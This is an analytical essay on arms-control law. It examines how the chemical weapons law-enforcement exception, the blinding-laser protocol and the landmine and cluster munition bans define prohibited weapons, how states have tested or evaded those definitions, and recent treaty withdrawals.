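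In October 2002, Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian special forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas, stormed the building and shot all the hostage-takers, many of whom were unconscious. The gas killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia said the agent was derived from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but never disclosed the exact formula. British government chemists later found two relatives of fentanyl, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

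The word "including" had left this hard case open. Russian forces were acting on Russian territory against people committing a serious crime, and their agent wasn't on Schedule 1. On the wide reading, their purpose was lawful, though they still had to show that the chemical's type and quantity suited it. On the narrow reading, they had used a chemical weapon, because an opioid that stops people breathing isn't a riot control agent.

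Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* in December 2011. The court examined whether Russia had protected the right to life and did not decide whether the gas complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accepted that the authorities had reason to fear mass killing and found no violation in their decision to storm the building and use gas. But it held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue badly, with poor evacuation and medical care, and by failing to investigate properly. The judgment therefore left open the use of the gas in another emergency if the rescue was properly planned and carried out.

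A dose of gas large enough to put every gunman in a theatre to sleep will kill some of the people nearby, because people breathe in different amounts and differ in age and health. Better ambulances would not have removed this main danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Russian researchers who told a symposium in 2005 that if 95 per cent effectiveness was essential, deaths were unavoidable. The ICRC's *Incapacitating chemical agents* (2013) describes an expert meeting where participants found no scientific dividing line between a "lethal" agent and an "incapacitating" one. Some of the anaesthetics considered for police use are as toxic as some chemical warfare agents.

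Defenders of the Moscow operation could argue that the alternative was probably a gun battle in a building full of explosives, which might have killed far more people. That is a reasonable defense of one rescue, but a weaker argument for leaving the exception vague, because states that want such agents for rare sieges need to develop and store them in advance. An army could then use the same research and stocks in war.

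### The 2021 decision

Australia and Switzerland led a campaign to settle the issue. In 2015, Australia presented a paper, co-sponsored by 21 states, urging members to declare their positions on spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. According to slides by Dando (2020), Russia instead proposed a broader study of the use of riot control agents and the meaning of many terms. The study would have postponed an answer, though the request to define "central nervous system-acting chemicals" was reasonable.

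OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision the treaty's members adopted on 1 December 2021, affirms that using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law-enforcement purposes the treaty permits. According to the US State Department, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 52 states sponsored the decision and it passed by 85 votes to 10. About half of the 193 members therefore abstained or did not vote.

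Russia voted against it. A Russian diplomat told TASS, the state news agency, that OPCW bodies could decide only by consensus and that the decision had no legal or practical meaning. He was wrong about the procedure, because the convention tells members to seek consensus but allows them to settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The decision passed with 85 of the 95 votes cast.

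It is less clear what the decision binds anyone to do. Members adopted it as an interpretation, and supporters had stressed beforehand that it would create no new obligations. It carries most weight against the 85 states that voted for it, since they can hardly claim the wide reading now. Under the general law of treaties, later practice shapes a treaty's meaning if it establishes that the parties agree, and ten of them openly disagreed. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warned that those ten might not feel bound. An opponent could argue that the obligations it originally accepted never included this restriction.

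The decision is also narrow. It covers only aerosols that act on the central nervous system, although the State Department claimed that it had effectively ended the law-enforcement exemption. Police may still use tear gas, and the decision doesn't mention darts or injections. For the aerosols it does cover, the decision should apply to stockpiles as well as use. If spraying an anaesthetic at people is not a permitted purpose, then an anaesthetic held for that purpose is a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

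Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, also complained to TASS that the decision named no chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields. The decision doesn't restrict those uses. As in the argument over Novichoks, Russia was asking for a list of chemicals, while the treaty uses a purpose test.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The ban on using tear gas as a method of warfare is unambiguous, and the evidence from Ukraine suggests that Russian forces have violated it on a large scale. In May 2024, the US State Department accused Russia of using riot control agents this way and of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot qualify as a riot control agent. A few days later, the OPCW said the accusations it had received from both Russia and Ukraine were insufficiently substantiated. The Kyiv Independent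 noted that neither country had yet formally asked the OPCW to investigate.

Ukraine then requested technical help. The first report, by the OPCW (2024), concerned a trench near Illinka, where border guards heard a drone on 20 September 2024 and then something hitting the ground. A soldier went to look, found a silver canister and came back with streaming eyes. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. A second report in February 2025 confirmed CS in grenades from Ukrainian dugouts. The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), found CS in two grenades near Mariivka. It also found very low levels of CS on the remains of a drone that witnesses had seen approaching and then shot at.

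Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, so the OPCW's experts checked the handling records, the videos and their metadata, and interviewed witnesses. They did not name the attacker. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organization as saying that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". The findings prove that tear gas was present in Ukrainian front-line positions, but the case against Russia depends on other evidence. The UK (2024) cited footage, presented by a reporter for the Russian state broadcaster RT, of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade.

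In November 2026, Ukraine circulated a 79-page report on the Illinka attack to all OPCW members. Ukraine had used a form of OPCW support, available since 2018, for states investigating an attack on their own territory. Its investigators traced the grenades' origin and supply chain and named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect, according to h.ua's *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (2026). The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards. Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, but the OPCW has examined only a handful of them.

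Russia denies using illegal munitions. Its envoy said the new report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, including smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, but Ukraine denies using any riot control agents in the war. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents. They demanded that the next steps include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*).

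### Did the exception spread?

The evidence suggests that Russia has broken the ban in Ukraine. Russia has not defended dropping CS into trenches as law enforcement, and that defence would fail because the soldiers there are enemy combatants. According to Western intelligence findings reported by Reuters in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then fire on them. Americans did the same in Vietnam and could argue that the Geneva Protocol allowed it. Article I(5) removed that argument, so the wording has resisted redefinition even though it has not stopped troops from using the gas.

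The exception probably still made the violation easier. Because police may use CS, factories can make it openly and a state can keep CS grenades without having to justify them as weapons. An inspector who found a warehouse of CS hand grenades would struggle to tell whether they were meant for riot control or combat, whereas a warehouse of sarin would clearly be a violation. A total ban on tear gas would have removed this cover, but governments that relied on tear gas for policing would have been unlikely to sign.

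In Moscow, the law-enforcement exception did expand, from chemicals that sting the eyes to one that killed more than 120 hostages. Member states took 19 years to reject that expansion, and Russia does not accept their decision.

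## Blinding lasers: a ban on what a weapon is designed to do

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which relies on a purpose test, Protocol IV uses a design-intent test, so a laser that can blind may still be lawful if it was designed for another function.

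### How the ban came about

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, while most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

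The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that a blinded soldier was at least still alive, and that blindness was no worse than other war wounds, so one meeting compared the effects of different injuries. At the last meeting, the experts disagreed about whether blinding soldiers with lasers was already illegal, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule.

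International law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. But lawyers judge whether suffering is necessary by weighing it against the military advantage, and armies usually make that judgment about their own weapons. Carnahan (1996), who had reviewed weapons for the US Air Force, concluded in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* that blinding lasers were lawful, and the US Army's lawyers agreed. Sweden thought blinding lasers were illegal but wanted a treaty anyway, because a general principle could not give a definite answer about a new weapon.

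The CCW's first review conference, planned for September 1995, was supposed to be about landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers considered. By a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

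That spring, governments could no longer dismiss blinding lasers as science fiction. Norinco, a Chinese state company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to order the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that the army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

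The advocacy group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress called for a change of policy in July. On 31 August the army awarded a contract for the first fifty LCMS weapons. The next day, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations for a ban. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) welcomed the reversal but warned that the wording seemed written to let every existing American programme continue.

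### Why negotiators did not ban blinding itself

Sweden and the ICRC had both proposed simpler rules in August 1994. Sweden wanted to prohibit using lasers against people with "the intention or expected result of seriously damaging" their eyesight. The ICRC's version began, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Either rule would have covered a soldier who deliberately blinded someone with an ordinary laser rangefinder, whatever its designers had intended.

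The ICRC's first sentence found too little support because several countries would accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not on blinding by any means. The January draft restricted the rule to lasers. Britain and the United States still objected. Their troops routinely used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and both governments feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. The draft explicitly excluded accidents, but they didn't think this gave soldiers enough protection. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the people who might be blinded rather than about possible war criminals.

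The United States also rejected the phrase "method of warfare". According to Doswald-Beck, the phrase had already caused the United States difficulty in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it limits the use of tear gas. Germany then suggested a ban on ordering troops to blind people. China, whose own company had been selling a blinding laser that spring, objected that the ban would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative.

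Most delegations would have accepted a ban on blinding with lasers as a method of warfare, but the conference worked by consensus and had set aside only four half-days for lasers. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met informally and replaced the disputed ban with a duty to take precautions. They presented this as the only possible wording. Fifteen states said they would have preferred a stricter rule.

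### What each phrase lets through

Article 1 forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". It doesn't forbid making or storing them. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so it permits a laser whose ability to blind is a by-product. The US Army had already prepared this argument for the LCMS. A 1994 legal memorandum described the weapon's "primary effect" as disrupting optical and electro-optical devices, with an "ancillary" effect on people, and concluded that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not apply to it.

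In Vienna, the delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans said it covered a weapon with blinding as one of several functions, France understood it to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegations to write the American interpretation into the treaty. Article 1 therefore covers laser weapons specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This was an improvement because a manufacturer can't make a blinding weapon lawful by adding a second function.

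A manufacturer can still say that blinding is a side effect of its laser and not a function at all. Norinco's leaflet would have been strong evidence against that claim, but a more careful company could leave out the sentence about injuring eyes and sell the same laser. Doswald-Beck noticed that even before the ban, some publications had started to mention only the dazzling effects of new military lasers and play down the permanent ones.

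The ban on causing **"permanent blindness"** doesn't cover lasers that blind temporarily or cause lesser injuries. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It counts the loss as seriously disabling if visual acuity using both eyes is below 20/200, which means that someone can't see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have allowed more lasers.

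Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told delegates that visual acuity was the wrong measurement. Acuity scales measure blur, which suits cataracts, but lasers destroy patches of the retina. He recommended describing the disability in words. Some delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed a figure too. Read literally, the definition excludes a laser that destroys one eye and spares the other, or one that destroys side vision and leaves the centre sharp. It would be hard to build a weapon that did this reliably, so the gap probably matters more in legal arguments after an injury than in weapon design.

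"Unenhanced vision" means sight with the naked eye, glasses or contact lenses, so the ban does not cover a weapon designed to blind people who are looking through binoculars or a gunner's sight. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a laser like the LCMS would leave the binoculars intact, and their lenses would intensify the beam and focus it on the most sensitive part of the eye.

Article 3 excludes from the ban blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that this could not excuse deliberately blinding someone through binoculars. A laser aimed at an electronic sensor might accidentally hit a bystander's eye, but a laser aimed into binoculars directly injures the person looking through them. She was right about Article 3, but a weapon designed only to blind people through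 magnifying optics appears to fall outside Article 1, so it needs no exemption.

**Article 2** requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including by training their troops. It is the closest provision to an effects test because it applies to an ordinary rangefinder as well as to a weapon. Doswald-Beck took it to mean that commanders can't order soldiers to blind people with other lasers. But it too protects only unenhanced vision, and armed forces largely decide for themselves what is feasible. Austria proposed a duty to consult about compliance disputes, but the conference dropped it, mainly for lack of time.

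### The weapons that were cancelled

On 5 October, the day negotiators settled the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the LCMS programme. It announced the decision a week later. The army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the weapons. Perry's spokesman said the United States should lead by "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intentionally designed to blind people. That promise went further than the protocol, which doesn't restrict development. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its laser from sale.

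The treaty's wording can't have been the only reason for the American decision. Army lawyers had prepared an argument that the LCMS was lawful. The phrase "one of their combat functions" weakened that argument, but "unenhanced vision" still gave it some support. The protocol also had no legal force until July 1998. The Pentagon gave up a weapon it might have been able to defend legally, probably because keeping it would have been embarrassing after Perry's announcement. Doswald-Beck observed that states were following the protocol's general intent rather than exploiting its apparent exemption for lasers used against optics.

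### Dazzlers and distance

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily. Britain put one on warships in the early 1980s and later discontinued it. American troops took experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995 to help cover the withdrawal of UN forces. Their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited the troops from dazzling anyone, but Marines dispersed a crowd by shining a laser on one man's chest. American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq.

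Whether a beam dazzles or injures depends partly on distance. A beam that widens by one metre for every kilometre it travels is a metre across at a kilometre but only ten centimetres across at 100 metres, where its light is a hundred times as intense. Because the eye focuses this light onto a tiny spot on the retina, a beam that causes nothing worse than glare at a kilometre may burn the retina at 100 metres. Binoculars increase the danger, since a 50-millimetre lens collects about fifty times as much light as a 7-millimetre pupil. Doswald-Beck estimated that battlefield lasers meant to damage sensors could permanently blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or even a kilometre, and could do the same to someone using optics at several kilometres.

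She concluded that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. Carnahan quotes an ICRC brochure that made the same claim and observes that the claim implied a ban on every use of lasers to impair enemy vision. The claim is a little too strong, because a weak beam can dazzle someone at night without being able to injure them up close. But armies want dazzlers that work at long range and in daylight, which takes more power and creates a larger danger zone near the laser.

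Protocol IV permits dazzlers because they are not designed to blind permanently. If a soldier fires one at a driver who is much too close and destroys the driver's retina, the state can call the injury incidental, and the remaining question is whether it took feasible precautions. An army that switches to a laser that only dazzles has done what the delegates wanted, which was to prevent permanent blindness. The switch becomes evasion if the army knows that its "dazzler" routinely blinds people at the distances where soldiers use it.

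### Reported incidents since 2024

Most of the recent reports of military lasers come from confrontations between countries that are not at war. In September 2024, a Chinese navy missile boat repeatedly aimed a high-intensity laser at a Philippine fisheries patrol plane, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Missile Boats Use Laser to Harass Philippine Patrol Plane* (2024). That December, the Philippine fisheries bureau (BFAR) accused a suspected Chinese ship of pointing a laser at two Philippine civilian vessels for about five minutes, according to Manila Bulletin's *BFAR accuses 'Chinese' ship of laser-pointing at Hasa-Hasa Shoal* (2024).

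In July 2025, Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. The aircraft's crew abandoned the mission and returned to Djibouti. Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* noted that it was not immediately clear whether the laser was a weapon or a guidance system. According to the Royal Navy (2025), the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft tracking the ship in November 2025.

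None of these accounts describes a permanent injury. The most serious harm in similar cases occurred in 2018, when the Pentagon said two American pilots near Djibouti had suffered minor injuries, and in 2023, when a Philippine coast guard crew reported temporary blindness. A viral story in late November 2026 claimed that a Chinese laser had blinded a Filipino soldier, but VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found the story was fake.

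These incidents are poor evidence that the protocol has eroded. Austria had proposed that it apply in peacetime too, but delegates agreed to cover only international and civil wars. When a Chinese destroyer aimed a laser at an American patrol aircraft in 2020, the US Navy therefore cited other rules, including a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea. According to Seapower, this code specifically addresses lasers that could harm people or equipment. The incidents do suggest that crews have become used to pointing lasers at other people's eyes, which the protocol's supporters hoped to make unthinkable.

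### Did the ban succeed, and at what?

No army is known to field lasers meant to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published in 2015 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, credits the protocol with keeping these weapons out of arsenals while other uses of lasers expanded. It suggests that the stigma the ban created may have restrained even states that never joined, and it offers the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons.

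The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed that same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She accepted that the ban had been extremely successful, but argued that this was because it was clear, narrow and easy to obey. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and could often achieve the same military result with dazzlers. They could also keep lasers that kill, and lasers for aiming, even if these sometimes blinded people. She called the distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre" but thought the politics explained it.

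Others have attacked that distinction more directly. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* asks whether it is wise to ban a particular technology based on the science and emotions of one period. An earlier article there argued that better treatments for blindness would undermine the ICRC's claim that victims could never recover. That is a fair warning about writing medical assumptions into a treaty, but the prospect of a future treatment does little for soldiers blinded before it exists.

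Much of the evidence for Crootof's view comes from supporters of the ban. In 1995, Human Rights Watch interviewed people involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. They were heavy, expensive and unreliable, and by some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding any of them. In 2015, the organization conceded that blinding lasers would not have been groundbreaking.

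Parts of the US military did want these weapons. By 1992, the Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all set out requirements for small laser weapons, and in 1995 the Army was ready to start buying. Without the campaign for a ban, it would probably have received at least its first fifty LCMS weapons, and other armies might have copied them. The campaign stopped a real programme while its support was weak and it was still easy to stop.

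The record provides much less evidence about the protocol's definition, because no known case has tested whether the words "specifically designed" would stop an army that wanted to blind people. Such an army could describe its weapon as an anti-optics laser or a dazzler, and governments have no inspectors to check what the designers intended.

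## Landmines and cluster munitions: definitions by effect, and withdrawal

Governments banned blinding lasers when armies had barely begun to buy them. Anti-personnel mines were harder to ban because soldiers had relied on them for more than a century, but 122 countries signed a total ban in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2008, many of the same governments banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Unlike the laser protocol, the mine and cluster munition treaties have both had members that badly wanted the banned weapons back.

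### What sets off the mine

In the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, each party to the Ottawa Convention promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* gives the definition, which covers any mine that disables, injures or kills people and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". "Designed" refers here mainly to what sets off the fuse, whereas in the laser protocol it refers to the injury the maker intended. An engineer with a captured mine can measure how much pressure fires it, whatever the manufacturer calls it, so in practice the definition is close to an effects test.

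In May 1996, governments had agreed a looser protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. It covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. A manufacturer could therefore sell a mine that either a truck or a pedestrian would detonate, and call it primarily an anti-vehicle mine. Many anti-tank mines carry anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to lift or disarm the mine. Germany and several other governments said "primarily" was meant only to keep such a device from turning an anti-tank mine into an anti-personnel one. The Ottawa drafters deleted the word and instead added a sentence to the definition, under which a mine designed to be detonated by a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device.

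A smaller dispute remained over anti-vehicle mines with very sensitive fuses, such as a tripwire or a tilt rod, a thin upright stick that fires the mine when pushed over. A farmer walking through a field can set one off as easily as a tank can. The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines regard such a mine as an anti-personnel mine, because ordinary contact by a person explodes it. They argue that the exemption for anti-handling devices doesn't apply, because the convention defines these as devices that respond to tampering or other intentional disturbance, and the farmer doesn't disturb the mine intentionally. Governments including Britain, France, Germany and Japan replied that the convention doesn't apply to anti-vehicle mines at all.

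The campaigners seem to have the better reading, because it is odd to describe a mine that goes off when someone brushes past it as designed for vehicles "as opposed to" people. But "designed" can also mean what the maker had in mind, and members have never settled which meaning applies. Canada's statute, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, so it applies to a soldier who rigs a tripwire to a lawful weapon. But the exemption for vehicle mines uses the same three words, so an owner's claim to have intended a mine for vehicles could help exempt it.

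The definition excludes weapons that a soldier fires by remote control. The best known is the Claymore, a curved plate of explosive that throws about 700 steel balls in one direction. A member may use it if a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, because no "presence, proximity or contact" has set it off. Connecting the same Claymore to a tripwire makes it a banned mine. This distinction reflects the campaigners' main objection to mines, which was that a mine explodes under whoever comes along, possibly years after the war. A Claymore on a switch kills people just as well, but a person has to choose the moment.

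### The exemptions Washington wanted

The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 with a list of proposed changes. According to the Arms Control Association, these included an exemption for the Korean Peninsula and a new definition that would permit some American anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines. The other governments overwhelmingly rejected both.

The Korean argument was serious. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and American commanders expected mines to slow a North Korean invasion until reinforcements arrived. But other governments also had dangerous borders. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did not join the convention until 2012. An exemption for Korea would have left the negotiators with no good reason to refuse the next government that asked for one.

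The second request was an attempted redefinition. American aircraft and artillery could scatter anti-tank mines mixed with anti-personnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from clearing a path by hand. American officials argued that the anti-personnel mines in these mixtures served the same purpose as the anti-handling devices that other countries were allowed to keep. Until then, the United States had itself called them anti-personnel mines. The argument also didn't fit the text, because an anti-handling device has to be part of the mine it protects, linked to it, attached to it or placed under it, and these were separate mines lying a few metres away.

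These American mines destroyed themselves after a set time, usually hours or days, and any that failed to do so were supposed to stop working when their batteries ran down. A mine that works this way cannot kill a child ten years later, which is a humanitarian advantage, but while it is live a refugee can set it off as easily as a soldier can. An exception for self-destructing mines would also have kept the expensive mines of rich armies legal while banning the cheap ones of poor armies, so poor countries had little reason to accept it.

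President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it behaved much like a member. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, records that the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This restraint rested on presidential policy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded on 2 December 2025. His memo removed the geographic limits on American mines and let regional commanders decide where to use the "non-persistent" kind.

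### Five conditions for a lawful cluster weapon

The Convention on Cluster Munitions covers any conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than" 20 kilograms. The drafters foresaw at least one way around this definition. Some bomblets are released from a dispenser that stays attached to the aircraft, and a lawyer could have argued that such a dispenser isn't a munition, so the convention bans those bomblets too.

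Article 2(2)(c) then takes a weapon out of the ban if it has all of these characteristics:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery whose exhaustion leaves the submunition unable to explode.

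The negotiators had recent evidence that self-destruction alone was not enough. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent of Israel's M85 bomblets, which had a mechanical self-destruct device, would fail to explode, but investigators in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found a failure rate of about 10 per cent. A limit on the failure rate would therefore have depended on test conditions that armies controlled, whereas anyone can count and weigh submunitions.

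BONUS, a 155 mm artillery shell made in Sweden and France, meets the conditions. It releases two submunitions, each weighing about 6.5 kilograms. They spin as they descend, scan the ground for a vehicle and fire a metal slug through its roof. A submunition that finds no vehicle destroys itself. Germany's SMArt 155 works similarly. An older American shell of the same calibre scatters 88 bomblets that have no sensors.

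Sceptics can fairly call this exception a loophole, because it fits shells that companies in Sweden, France and Germany were making, and all three countries joined the convention. The conditions also require certain features without setting standards for how well they perform. A sensor that "detects and engages" one object could target a bus and still meet the conditions, and no rule specifies how often the self-destruct mechanism must work.

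The conditions are nevertheless tied quite closely to the harm. The convention's text gives their purpose as avoiding indiscriminate area effects and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. A manufacturer that used the exception to the full, with nine submunitions just over four kilograms each, would have a payload of more than 36 kilograms, too heavy for an ordinary 155 mm shell. Even a larger rocket would leave at most nine duds. The exception also excludes some weapons marketed as having similar technology. The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters, which launch 40 sensor-guided warheads of about 3.4 kilograms each, so it has too many warheads and they are too light. After the Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015, investigators found warheads that had neither exploded nor destroyed themselves.

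Canada's cluster munitions statute copies the five conditions but does not include the statement of purpose among them. A Canadian court would therefore have a checklist, which is easier to apply but also slightly easier to design weapons around.

Both treaties also let members keep a few banned weapons for training and research, and members have not used this exemption to build reserve stocks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) reports that members have destroyed 179 million submunitions. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), Germany, which had kept the most live submunitions, had fewer than 5,000.

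### Fighting beside an ally that uses them

Cooperation with allies that never joined is a harder problem for the cluster convention. Many members belong to NATO with the United States, which does not accept the ban. Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the convention prohibits. A strict reading could have made it risky to share a headquarters with the Americans. Article 21 therefore lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, but requires them to discourage that use. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munition.

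That last limit doesn't settle whether a member may request the use of cluster munitions when control is shared. Canada's statute allows its forces to do so. It also allows Canadian commanders in joint operations to direct an activity that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2024) rejects such readings, arguing that Article 21 protects mere participation in joint operations, and that storing or transporting an ally's cluster munitions, or helping to plan their use, remains prohibited assistance. Otherwise, it argues, the convention would require members to discourage use while letting them encourage it. This argument from the convention's purpose is persuasive, but governments that wanted Article 21 can reply that the clause has little point if it permits nothing that Article 1 forbids.

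The dispute became practical after July 2023, when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. A US Army spokesperson confirmed to a German broadcaster that some had come from an American base at Miesau in Germany, a party to the ban whose own law forbids moving the weapons into, out of or through its territory. German officials said they could not confirm that the munitions had been there. The ban was weakened through the interpretation of the word "assist", since nobody disputed that the shells were cluster munitions and Germany hadn't fired or sold any.

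### The members that left

Lithuania had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions. In July 2024 its government decided to leave the convention, citing the need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions" against growing regional threats. It submitted its notice of withdrawal four days before the members' annual meeting, which it did not attend. No country had previously left a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons.

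In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention too, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments pointed to Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine. They then submitted their withdrawals (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each took effect after six months, Poland's last, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

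| State | Treaty | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Ottawa | Announced suspension on 21 July 2025 | Members reject it; Ukraine remains bound |

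Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way. Under Article 20, a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war, and its foreign ministry said Russia's use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The convention has no provision for suspension, and at their meeting in December 2025, members stated that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". Their reading is hard to dispute, because a rule against leaving in wartime would be pointless if a member could suspend its obligations until the war was over. Ukraine's legal position is therefore weaker than that of the states that withdrew, although it may have a stronger case for needing mines than any of them.

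By late 2026, 162 countries were still bound by the Ottawa Convention, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The campaigners' annual survey had found Ukraine using anti-personnel mines. It also reported new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the convention, but did not establish who had laid them.

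The cluster convention had 112 members, as it had before Lithuania left, because Vanuatu had joined. Mines Action Canada (2026) reported no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since joining. However, investigators had yet to identify who used cluster munitions in Mali, a member state, that May. Non-members Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine had used them in the previous year. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the United States and Türkiye had recently disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine.

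### What an open exit is worth

Many members regard the withdrawals as a failure. Prince Mired of Jordan, the Ottawa Convention's special envoy, warned that the convention could lose its "teeth". The December 2025 meeting expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. A ban on a weapon matters most when war is close, so a promise to obey it means little if a government keeps that promise only until it feels threatened. Finland, Lithuania and Poland gave proper notice that they were withdrawing, but the new mines they plan to make will still harm anyone who steps on them.

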